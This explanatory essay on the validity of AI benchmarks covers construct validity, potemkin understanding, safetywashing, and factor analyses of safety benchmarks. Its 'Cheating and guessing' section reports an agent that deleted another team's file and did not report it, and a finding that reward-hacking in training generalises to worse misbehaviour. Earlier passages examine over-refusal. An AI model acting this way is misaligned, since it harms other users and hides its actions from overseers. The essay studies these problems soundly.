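Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to AI benchmarks. A researcher first states the conclusion she wants to draw, then lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each assumption, and finally narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They write the logic as

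M ∧ A → I,

where M is the measured performance, A is the set of assumptions and I is the inference. For the modest inference that a model will do about as well on more questions of the same kind, the assumptions are mainly statistical. The questions must be a large enough random sample of that kind, and nobody may have used them to build the model. An inference about reasoning or understanding needs many more assumptions, and a larger sample of questions doesn't supply them.

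Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offer a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes mercury expand. It was valid before anyone could prove it, and it stays valid even if a hospital makes bad decisions based on the readings. In a related paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate what validity means from how to know whether a test is valid and when to use its scores.

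Some of this disagreement is about words. Suppose a company hires cleaners by their scores on an accurate algebra test. Borsboom would call the test valid and the hiring policy bad, while Messick would say that the company's use of the scores isn't valid, but both would tell the company to stop hiring cleaners this way.

Borsboom and Messick differ more seriously about properties that may not exist. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, points out that under Borsboom's definition nothing can measure a trait that isn't there. Judges who threw suspected witches into ponds might have agreed perfectly about who floated, and the results might have matched the neighbours' suspicions, but the judges still weren't measuring witchcraft. Someone following Messick would probably reject the pond test too, but because its predictions fail when the people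 who floated turn out to have no magical powers.

Borsboom's definition is also a problem for properties made up of several components. Physical fitness consists of strength and stamina, so it doesn't cause them. A combined fitness score would therefore fail Borsboom's condition, although a test of strength alone could pass it. An intelligence index would also fail if its categories are components of intelligence.

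People disagree about whether language models understand, and they mean different things by the word. *Understanding Large Language Models* summarises Mitchell and Krakauer's account, in which understanding is causal knowledge about concepts, and concepts are internal models of things in the world and of oneself. A system that learns from correlations between words may never acquire such knowledge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes "instrumental knowledge" as an alternative label for statistical connections that produce useful predictions without a human grasp of concepts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) goes further and credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas, including the ability to apply a rule systematically to new cases. It says they lack human, experiential understanding, partly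 because they have no bodies and do not learn continuously.

On Borsboom's view, a benchmark designer must say which of these attributes the test is meant to measure, then show that the attribute exists in models and affects their scores. This is easier for functional understanding, because researchers can alter a task so that familiar word patterns no longer help and check whether models still perform well. On Messick's view, the designer can also make a narrower claim, such as that the model answers questions about short passages accurately, which may be enough for a law firm that wants a system to find dates in contracts.

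### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, came with a much broader claim when it appeared in 2018. It combined nine English-language tasks. One was to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, another whether a film review was favourable, and several whether one sentence meant the same as another or followed from it. As Raji and colleagues describe, GLUE's creators contrasted it with tests of systems built for a single task or subject, and suggested that success on such a varied set would show at least progress towards general language understanding.

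Systems passed the score of non-expert humans on GLUE in little more than a year. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a harder set of tasks in the same format, including working out what a pronoun refers to and whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Systems passed its human baseline in early 2021, less than two years later.

By then researchers had found that systems could get many of the answers right without doing what the tasks were supposed to require. In one GLUE task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple program could choose correctly about 53 per cent of the time after reading only the second sentence, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues,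 such as often using words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found that models trained on this task relied heavily on words that appeared in both sentences. Such a model might conclude from "the pilot was thanked by the singer" that the pilot thanked the singer.

In Messick's terms, these clues made the task easy for reasons unrelated to the property. But removing them would not be enough to justify the name. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, as a benchmark whose target was too loosely specified to test. Nobody had said which tasks general language understanding includes, so there was no way to check whether the eight or nine chosen were a fair sample.

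Benchmarks still often saturate quickly, meaning that the best systems soon score too close together for the test to separate them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, report a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. They add that saturation doesn't prove a benchmark invalid, since a good test can become too easy.

### Potemkin understanding

Many AI benchmarks borrow their questions from school and professional exams, which people trust because they work reasonably well on people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that these exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, a pupil who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake every time, so a teacher can find it with a question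 or two.

Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a formal argument. An interpretation f of a concept is a rule that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct. H is the set of interpretations that people have in practice, and M is the set that models have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in H that agrees with f* on all of them must be f*. A person who answers every keystone question correctly has therefore understood the concept.

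A model may have an interpretation outside H that agrees with f* on the keystone but is wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the story about the Russian minister Potemkin. They conclude that an exam made for people is a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

That is slightly stronger than what they prove. The exam works for models if M is the same as H, but it could also work if they differed, as long as no mistaken interpretation in M passes the keystone. The exam might catch a misunderstanding that only a model would have, but a teacher's experience with pupils gives no assurance that it will.

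To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and asked seven models to define each one. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | about 27% |
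| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it, and then correctly identified its words as not rhyming. A person who gave that explanation would normally be able to find a rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers were consistent. Each model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later classified it as one or the other. The classification conflicted with what the model had meant to produce about 11 per cent of the time overall, with rates of 32 per cent for GPT-4o and under 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

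A further test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers, along with versions it had deliberately made slightly wrong. In about 31 per cent of its grades, it either rejected its original answer or accepted an altered one. For example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model makes a mistake and then approves it.

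### How far the comparison with people holds

The published error rates are easy to misread because only one of the three was rescaled. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50 per cent errors, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rate to make 1 stand for guessing, and reported 0.55. They did not double the rates for generating and editing, where models got 40 per cent of the tasks wrong. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, accuses them of making the numbers look bigger, but mistakenly halves all three rates.

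The post's better objection is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. They say only that a person who understood the concept would not make some of the models' mistakes. Even the critic doubts that people would fail as often as 20 to 30 per cent of the time, but without a human baseline nobody knows how much of the gap is specific to models.

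People also make mistakes when they apply concepts they understand. Someone who knows what a haiku is may miscount the syllables in "fire". The formal argument doesn't allow for such mistakes, because it assumes that each person has one fixed interpretation and applies it perfectly. If a single error is enough to show that a model lacks understanding, most people would fail the same standard.

A stricter keystone might address the objection about memorised definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues tried requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition, which helped only modestly. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then got ten more questions right in a row. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would do this in only about 35 per cent of attempts.

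The self-grading rate may partly reflect a bias in the grader. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that six models were poor at accepting correct definitions but much better at spotting faulty ones. The paper attributes this to a superficial grasp of how the terms relate. Another possible explanation is that models have learned to find fault when asked to check something. A model with that habit could reject its own correct answer about cousins even though it understands the concept.

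Evidence from personality testing supports the general warning about human tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three models given a standard personality questionnaire tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. A common check of whether answers are consistent could still give good results. So a test given to models instead of people can keep some statistical signs of quality but lose the structure that made its scores meaningful.

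*Language Models Model Language* (2025) replies to other sceptics, who deny that models understand because the models lack "deep structure" or a connection between words and experience. It objects that these requirements come from the sceptics' own theories of language. That objection may be fair, but it doesn't apply to Mancoridis and colleagues, who require only that a model use the concepts it has defined, which doesn't depend on any particular theory of language.

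The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are poor evidence about systems in late 2026. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates, because a newer model may write perfect haikus and still have misunderstandings that no exam writer has thought of.

### Following rules in an invented language

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of what models can do. "Stochastic parrot" is a phrase from 2021 for a system that strings words together by their statistics, without reference to meaning. To test the strongest version of that idea, they described the rules of invented languages to models without giving examples of correct output, which looks nothing like ordinary text in these languages. Searches of eight large collections of training text found no sign that models could have copied the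 answers.

The five set-ups were GPT-4o, OLMo, an early-stage version of Llama, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. Each tried every rule 50 times. In one group of tasks, the models wrote a story after reading a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The rare pairs made up about 0.2 per cent of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story when it was told to write an ordinary English story, and 57 per cent when it was told to treat the pairs as the building blocks of a new language. Having seen the list can't by itself explain that difference. Only Llama showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

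In another group, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb next to each main verb. When also told to make the second verb unrelated in meaning, all five set-ups chose less similar verbs. Neighbouring words in normal text tend to be related, so the models had to go against a strong pattern to follow the instruction.

The hardest tasks were translations. In the first, the ending "-qw" marks the past in one invented language and the future in another, so copying the endings across gives the wrong tense. All the set-ups came closer to the right answer than random text did. The second had about 17 rules, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with written reasoning typically scored 0.65 out of 1 for similarity to the right answer. GPT-4o was next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

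Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can sometimes form abstractions based on meaning. They call the results preliminary and do not equate this ability with human understanding. A few clear successes are enough to refute the claim that models only ever use surface patterns. Those successes are compatible with the potemkin results, because a model can follow the meaning of an instruction in one task and, in another, misapply a concept it has defined.

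Zimmerman and colleagues also distrust standard benchmarks. OLMo had scored 86 per cent on a benchmark of following instructions and 88 per cent on GSM8K, yet showed no measurable sign of following the rules in the hardest translation. They think the likeliest explanation is that at least some benchmarks lack construct validity. But this inference conflicts with their principle, applied elsewhere, that failing a hard task doesn't show that a model hasn't represented the rule. Applying 17 rules in unfamiliar characters may simply be difficult, and a fluent speaker of English might fail too. Their more general point is stronger, that a plausible answer alone doesn't show whether it came from surface patterns or from a grasp of meaning. Tests in which the two would lead to different answers can help to tell them apart.

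### How often benchmark papers offer evidence

Bean and colleagues looked at how often AI benchmark developers provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for words such as "benchmark" and "language model" left 2,189 papers, and a small AI model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

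Most of the papers, 78.2 per cent, defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Bean and colleagues found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4 per cent, but they counted generously, since this could include the designers' own suggestion that their benchmark captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others for similar properties, which is the first step towards convergent evidence.

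Just 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. But an uncertainty estimate doesn't establish construct validity, because a benchmark can measure word overlap precisely and still not measure understanding.

The review has weaknesses. One main reviewer coded each paper, and when a second person recoded 46 of them, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. People can disagree about whether a definition is contested, so the 47.8 per cent is approximate. The AI model that screened the papers may have discarded some relevant ones. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, including some of the most influential. If Schimmack is right that psychologists seldom test the validity of their own measures,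 psychology's record is not an obvious standard for AI researchers.

### A compass or a certificate

How much evidence a benchmark needs depends on its use. Koyejo (2026), in *Compass and certificate*, thinks many arguments about benchmarks make no progress because the two sides have different uses in mind. A researcher comparing two training methods can use a benchmark as a compass, which needs to rank them correctly. A hospital or regulator deciding whether a system is good enough to use needs something closer to a certificate, which requires the score itself to be meaningful.

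Mistakes also harm different people. If a development team misreads a compass, it may waste a few weeks of training on an improvement that wasn't there. If a regulator relies on a bad certificate, patients or customers who had no say may suffer. A company can try a system before committing to it, but a regulator often has to decide based on evidence that developers provide in advance, and developers have reason to aim for whatever score the rules require. Koyejo thinks researchers mostly don't yet know how to build a certificate for general-purpose AI.

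*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that a ranking can stay the same when the scores change. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers used for years to compare systems that recognise objects. Recht and colleagues made a new test set of 10,000 pictures by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions.

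Every model did worse on the new pictures, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 83 per cent to 72, and AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, fell from 57 to 44. But the order hardly changed. The new accuracy was roughly

1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points,

so a model that had been 10 points ahead of another was now about 11 points ahead.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the models scored lower on the new test because its pictures were a little harder. When they used only the easiest pictures they had collected, the models got almost their original scores. If the drop had come from years of competition fitting the models to the particular pictures in the old test, the later models should have lost the most, because their designers had had more chances to adjust to those pictures, but they lost slightly less than the earlier models.

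Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the unexplained drop in scores to how Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets. Recht's team had recorded how often workers agreed that a picture fitted its label, as a guide to the picture's quality. These rates were noisy estimates, and matching pictures by noisy estimates can make one set systematically harder. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The scores had therefore fallen largely because of details of picture selection that few people who quoted them would have known about, not because the models had become much worse at recognising objects.

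This supports using ImageNet to compare models, but not treating a score of 83 per cent as a guarantee of how well a model will work in, say, a car's camera. Koyejo cautions that rankings can also be unreliable, especially when some developers have trained their models for the test more than others. New questions of the same kind also can't show that the test measures the right property, because two models could keep their order on a new set of GLUE questions while both still relied on matching words.

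## What safety scores measure

A system that knows nothing and answers every message with "I can't help with that" would get a perfect score on a test that counts harmful answers. The score is right in one sense, because the system can't help anyone do harm. But people who ask whether a system is safe want to know whether it avoids harm when it does help its users.

Defining safety as refusing dangerous requests ignores the harm that refusals can cause. A nurse who asks for the largest safe dose of a painkiller gets the same refusal as a poisoner, and if she then has to guess the dose, an accident becomes more likely. Defining safety as a lack of dangerous knowledge has a similar problem. A system that can't help a poisoner because it knows no chemistry also can't warn a parent against mixing bleach with ammonia. Its score also doesn't predict whether it would refuse the poisoner or help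 him after an upgrade gave it that knowledge.

Real benchmarks can reward refusal in the same way. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Five reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, both tests of refusal, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

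If someone averaged the five refusal tests with OR-Bench-Hard, a system that refuses everything would get five perfect marks and a zero, for an average of 83 per cent. A system that refused 80 per cent of the harmful requests and answered 90 per cent of the harmless ones would average 82 per cent.

A high safety score might come from good judgement, blanket caution or, if the questions are hard to understand, general ability. Researchers try to separate these explanations by looking at which scores rise and fall together across many models.

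### How to extract a common factor

A common factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many scores. One way to look for it is principal component analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is an invented example with four models and two tests:

| Model | Maths | Reading | Standardised maths | Standardised reading | Component score |
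|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.90 |
| B | 40 | 72 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.63 |
| C | 60 | 76 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| D | 80 | 74 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.26 |

The first step is to standardise each column of scores by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Otherwise the maths test, where the models differ by up to 60 points, would count for far more than the reading test, where they differ by up to 6.

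Each model can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its standardised maths score on one axis and its standardised reading score on the other. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. For two positively correlated tests, this is always the diagonal where the two standardised scores are equal, so a model's component score is the sum of its two standardised scores divided by √2. C and D tie because C's lead in reading is as large as D's lead in maths.

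These two tests have a correlation of 0.8, and the component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the standardised scores. If k tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

When the correlations differ, the tests that correlate most strongly with the others get the most weight. The calculation produces a first component from any table, even one of random numbers, so finding one doesn't show that the models share a single underlying ability.

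### Safety benchmarks that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large test of this kind on safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. Across 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general capability, including GSM8K, they found that the first component accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation. With so few models, twelve unrelated tests would give roughly 20 per cent by chance. The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 0.675, for which the formula above gives 70.2 per cent. The large component therefore mostly reflects the fact that models good at one of these tests tended to be good at the rest.

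Ren and colleagues used each model's component score as its capability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, after reversing some safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They report these correlations as percentages, where 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

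| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holding conversations that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| BBQ, clear version | Using the evidence given about people from different social groups | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
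| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous version | Not guessing about people when there is no evidence | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with general capability about as closely as maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate with each other, which Ren and colleagues put at 81.5 per cent. They conclude that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability and to the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the rise in these scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. It relies on what psychologists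 call the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things must be different because they have different names.

The figure of around half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues include MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena because researchers have used them to measure alignment, or how well a system does what its operators want. They include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because its creators meant it for experiments on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. They include QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, for a similar reason. All four are among the nine benchmarks they name on which developers can improve scores just by making models more capable, but few people outside the field would have called any of the four a safety test.

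The sample was also small. With 26 models, a correlation of 62.1 per cent has a margin of error from about 31 to 81 per cent. The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to models larger than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Height is a good guide to vocabulary among children aged 5 to 18, but a poor one within a single class. Likewise, a benchmark's scores could correlate with capability across models of all sizes and still reflect real differences in safety among a few leading ones.

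Sometimes the metric itself brings capability in. A system is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the system's confidence and the outcome, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one. Lower is better. For a system that always states the same confidence c and is right a proportion p of the time, the score is

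(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

Only the (p − c)² term of the Brier score, the squared gap between accuracy and confidence, measures calibration. Suppose one system is right 90 per cent of the time and always claims to be certain. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Another is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.24. The overconfident system gets the lower, and therefore better, score because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 per cent between Brier scores and accuracy in language models. The correlation between calibration error alone and accuracy was 20.1 per cent.

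### When being more capable does make a system safer

Some of these correlations may be what a good test should show. A medical system that knows more about drug interactions will recommend fewer dangerous combinations, and a safety benchmark for medical advice should reward that. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but argue that safety research should aim for improvements beyond those developers would get anyway by making models more capable. If truthfulness improves with scale, researchers can spend their time on problems that will persist. They add that greater capability also makes some harms more likely, so overall risk may not have fallen even if scores on several safety tests rise with capability.

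This is good advice about where to direct research, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. A hospital choosing between two finished systems wants the one that makes fewer dangerous mistakes, whether that comes from safety research or a longer training run. A high correlation between safety scores and capability weakens a company's claim to have made special progress on safety, but its new model may still be safer in the respect that the benchmark tests.

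WMDP has the opposite problem. It tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a model gets a better safety score by answering more questions wrong, so a model that knew nothing would do very well. Ren and colleagues say that such benchmarks aren't prone to safetywashing, which is true, because making a model more capable tends to lower its score. But the biology score has a correlation of −87.5 per cent with capability, so it ranks models in nearly the reverse order of their capability. This correlation is even stronger than the one between MT-Bench and capability. WMDP is more useful for testing a method that removes dangerous knowledge from a single model, since researchers can check separately that the model has kept its other abilities.

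### Sorting questions instead of benchmarks

Ren and colleagues compared whole benchmarks. *BenchMIRT*, which the non-profit laboratory Ai2 published in September 2026, analyzes individual questions, so it can find differences within a benchmark. It uses the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six that test general reasoning and ten from a safety suite.

The method is a form of item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people. With two abilities, a common version is

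log(p / (1 − p)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d,

where p is the chance that a model passes the question, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and d represents the question's difficulty. The numbers a₁ and a₂ say how strongly the question separates models by each ability. If a₁ is 2 and a₂ is 0, one more unit of the first ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 7, and the other ability makes no difference. A computer estimates all these numbers together from the record of which models passed which questions.

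The program found two main dimensions without being told which benchmarks were about safety. Ai2 identified them as safety and general reasoning from the benchmarks that lined up with each, and the same two appeared when it repeated the analysis. This is some evidence that tests of harmful requests measure something other than general ability. The evidence would be stronger if the benchmarks hadn't come from those two groups, and Ai2 acknowledges that a different selection could produce different dimensions. The models were also all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and none came out after March 2025.

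Most of the benchmarks aligned with the dimension their names suggest, but BBQ, a test of social bias, aligned much more with reasoning. One of its questions describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber. To answer questions like this, a model has to keep track of who is who and determine whether the text gives enough evidence to choose between them. A low score may reflect a stereotype, such as that old people can't use phones, or only a failure to follow the text.

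*AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026) reports a similar argument from Koyejo's research at Stanford. A biased model can look unbiased if it spots trick questions and answers "don't know", while an unbiased model can look biased if it misses the trick. A metric that compares how often wrong answers follow the stereotype and how often they go against it could help with the unbiased model. If that model is guessing when it gets a question wrong, the two should be about equal. The metric wouldn't catch the biased model, because that model doesn't give any wrong answers.

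WMDP scores also correlated more strongly with reasoning than with safety, but the correlation was negative, so models that reasoned better scored lower. A model scores higher on this benchmark when it doesn't provide dangerous knowledge, whether it refuses or doesn't know the answer. As models learn more biology, they know more of the answers, and their scores fall unless they refuse more often.

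Some WildJailbreak prompts try to trick a model into helping with something harmful, and the model should refuse. Others are harmless but may look suspicious, and the model should help. Ai2 found that the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning. This may be because a model has to understand a request such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" to see that nobody will get hurt. If both kinds of prompt count equally, a system that refuses everything gets the same 50 per cent average as one that helps with everything. Reporting a separate score for each kind would show the difference between these systems.

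A benchmark's plain average is still useful even when its dimensions can be separated. Ai2 found that the average predicted how models would rank on unseen questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did. BenchMIRT's advantage is that it shows which dimensions contribute to the ranking.

### Three behaviours in HarmBench

HarmBench has direct requests, such as one for a phishing email, and requests with a longer context. It also has copyright questions, which are requests for protected text such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Ai2 found that the direct and contextual requests corresponded to safety, but the copyright questions did so much less.

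*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the scores of 81 models on HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages several safety benchmarks. It examines whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain those scores. On three of the benchmarks that might measure this tendency, the models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the time on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On HarmBench, the models passed 67 per cent of the time.

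Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80 per cent of the HarmBench results and used them to predict the rest. The best one-dimensional model typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72 per cent. A model with separate dimensions for the direct, contextual and copyright questions raised this to 77 per cent. The direct and contextual dimensions correlated at 0.785, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603.

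Their explanation is that reproducing a song depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never learned the lyrics passes the question even if it doesn't refuse, much as a model that lacks hazardous knowledge passes WMDP. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright questions, separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions in all five repeats, but only from about 75 to 76 per cent. Without those questions, HarmBench seems to come fairly close to measuring a single property.

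Combining the three can also distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal ability and found 13 questions that one company's models passed more often than the other's. When they instead matched models separately on each type of question, only one of these differences remained. Some apparent differences between the companies may therefore come from combining different types of question into one score, though the researchers warn that the closer matching could hide real differences.

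### How far the studies agree

Ren and colleagues and Ai2 used different methods but agree on several benchmarks. In both studies, WMDP scores fall as general ability rises, and greater capability alone doesn't explain resistance to jailbreaks. The studies agree only partly on BBQ. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the clear version, where the text supplies the evidence, closely followed capability, and they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting those scores as a safety result. But the more capable models did slightly worse on the ambiguous version, when they should have done better if spotting trick questions were all that mattered. Perhaps the models of 2024 were not yet good at spotting them, or the clear questions account for most of BBQ's link with reasoning in Ai2's results.

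The studies also differ in what they tested. Ren and colleagues compared each safety benchmark with capability, so they didn't test whether the benchmarks unrelated to capability were related to one another. Ai2 found a shared safety dimension, but the safety benchmarks it names are mostly about harmful requests.

The results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that a single dimension is too narrow to stand for safety as a whole. One factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation in their eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77 per cent. They called the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), so knowing how readily a model refuses would barely help you predict how truthful it is.

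Their suite had no benchmarks of general capability, however, and one of the two tests behind the truthfulness factor was TruthfulQA, whose scores correlated closely with capability in Ren and colleagues' results. The truthfulness factor may therefore partly reflect general capability. Adding capability benchmarks to the eight and repeating the analysis would test this.

### Cheating and guessing

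Two recent tests of whether people can trust OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave very different results. One is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, and measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent.

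Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the broader claim that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. There is some evidence for this in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which reports that Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore worrying, but a low rate doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

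In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AA-Omniscience, the factual test in its Intelligence Index. The model guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. An agent can respect the limits of a task and still state a wrong date with confidence, so the same model can score 99.2 per cent for not cheating and 41 per cent for not guessing. Averaging the two into a trust score would give about 70 per cent, which would mislead both a company that wants an agent to tidy its files and a librarian who wants reliable dates.

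The 59 per cent figure is also easy to misread because it excludes the questions that the model answered correctly. If one system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers. A second system that answers only 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 40 per cent of the other 80 gives 32 wrong answers, despite its lower rate.

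Results from one model can't show whether cheating and guessing usually go together. Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis don't test the same set of models, so someone would first have to collect both figures for each of the 20 models on Gray Swan's list.

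## Taking the score for the property

Suppose someone did collect the cheating and guessing figures for all 20 models, and found that the models that seldom cheat also seldom guess. A statistician could extract a common factor from the two sets. A journalist might then name it "trustworthiness" and report that some models cheat because they have less of it. That report could be wrong even if every figure were accurate, because a correlation between two behaviours doesn't show that one trait causes both. This mistake is called reification, which means treating a score, or a statistical summary of scores, as the property itself.

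### A right number and a wrong conclusion

Reification, or taking the score for the property, can happen even when the test is sound and nobody is trying to beat it. Suppose the manager of a swimming pool is hiring a lifeguard and times the applicants over 100 metres. Ana takes 70 seconds and Ben takes 74. The stopwatch is accurate, and neither knew about the test, so they couldn't train for it. The manager concludes that Ana is the better lifeguard. But keeping swimmers safe also depends on noticing trouble early and knowing how to resuscitate someone, and Ben may be much better at both.

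If the stopwatch had run fast for Ben, his time would contain measurement error. A better stopwatch would fix that, but it wouldn't stop the manager from confusing a fast time with being a good lifeguard. An operationalist manager wouldn't be confusing the two, because by "good lifeguard" he would mean only someone with a fast time, but parents who heard that the pool had good lifeguards would misunderstand him. Goodhart's law would apply if applicants heard about the test and gave up rescue practice to work on their sprint, making the times a worse guide than before. The manager made his mistake before anyone had a reason to do that.

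A manager can hire Ana on the evidence of her time without reifying it, if he keeps watching how she works because he knows the time could mislead him. He takes the score for the property when he stops counting other evidence. For example, a child might get into difficulty while Ana is looking the other way, and the manager might reply that she is still his best lifeguard because she has the best time.

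### The argument over general intelligence

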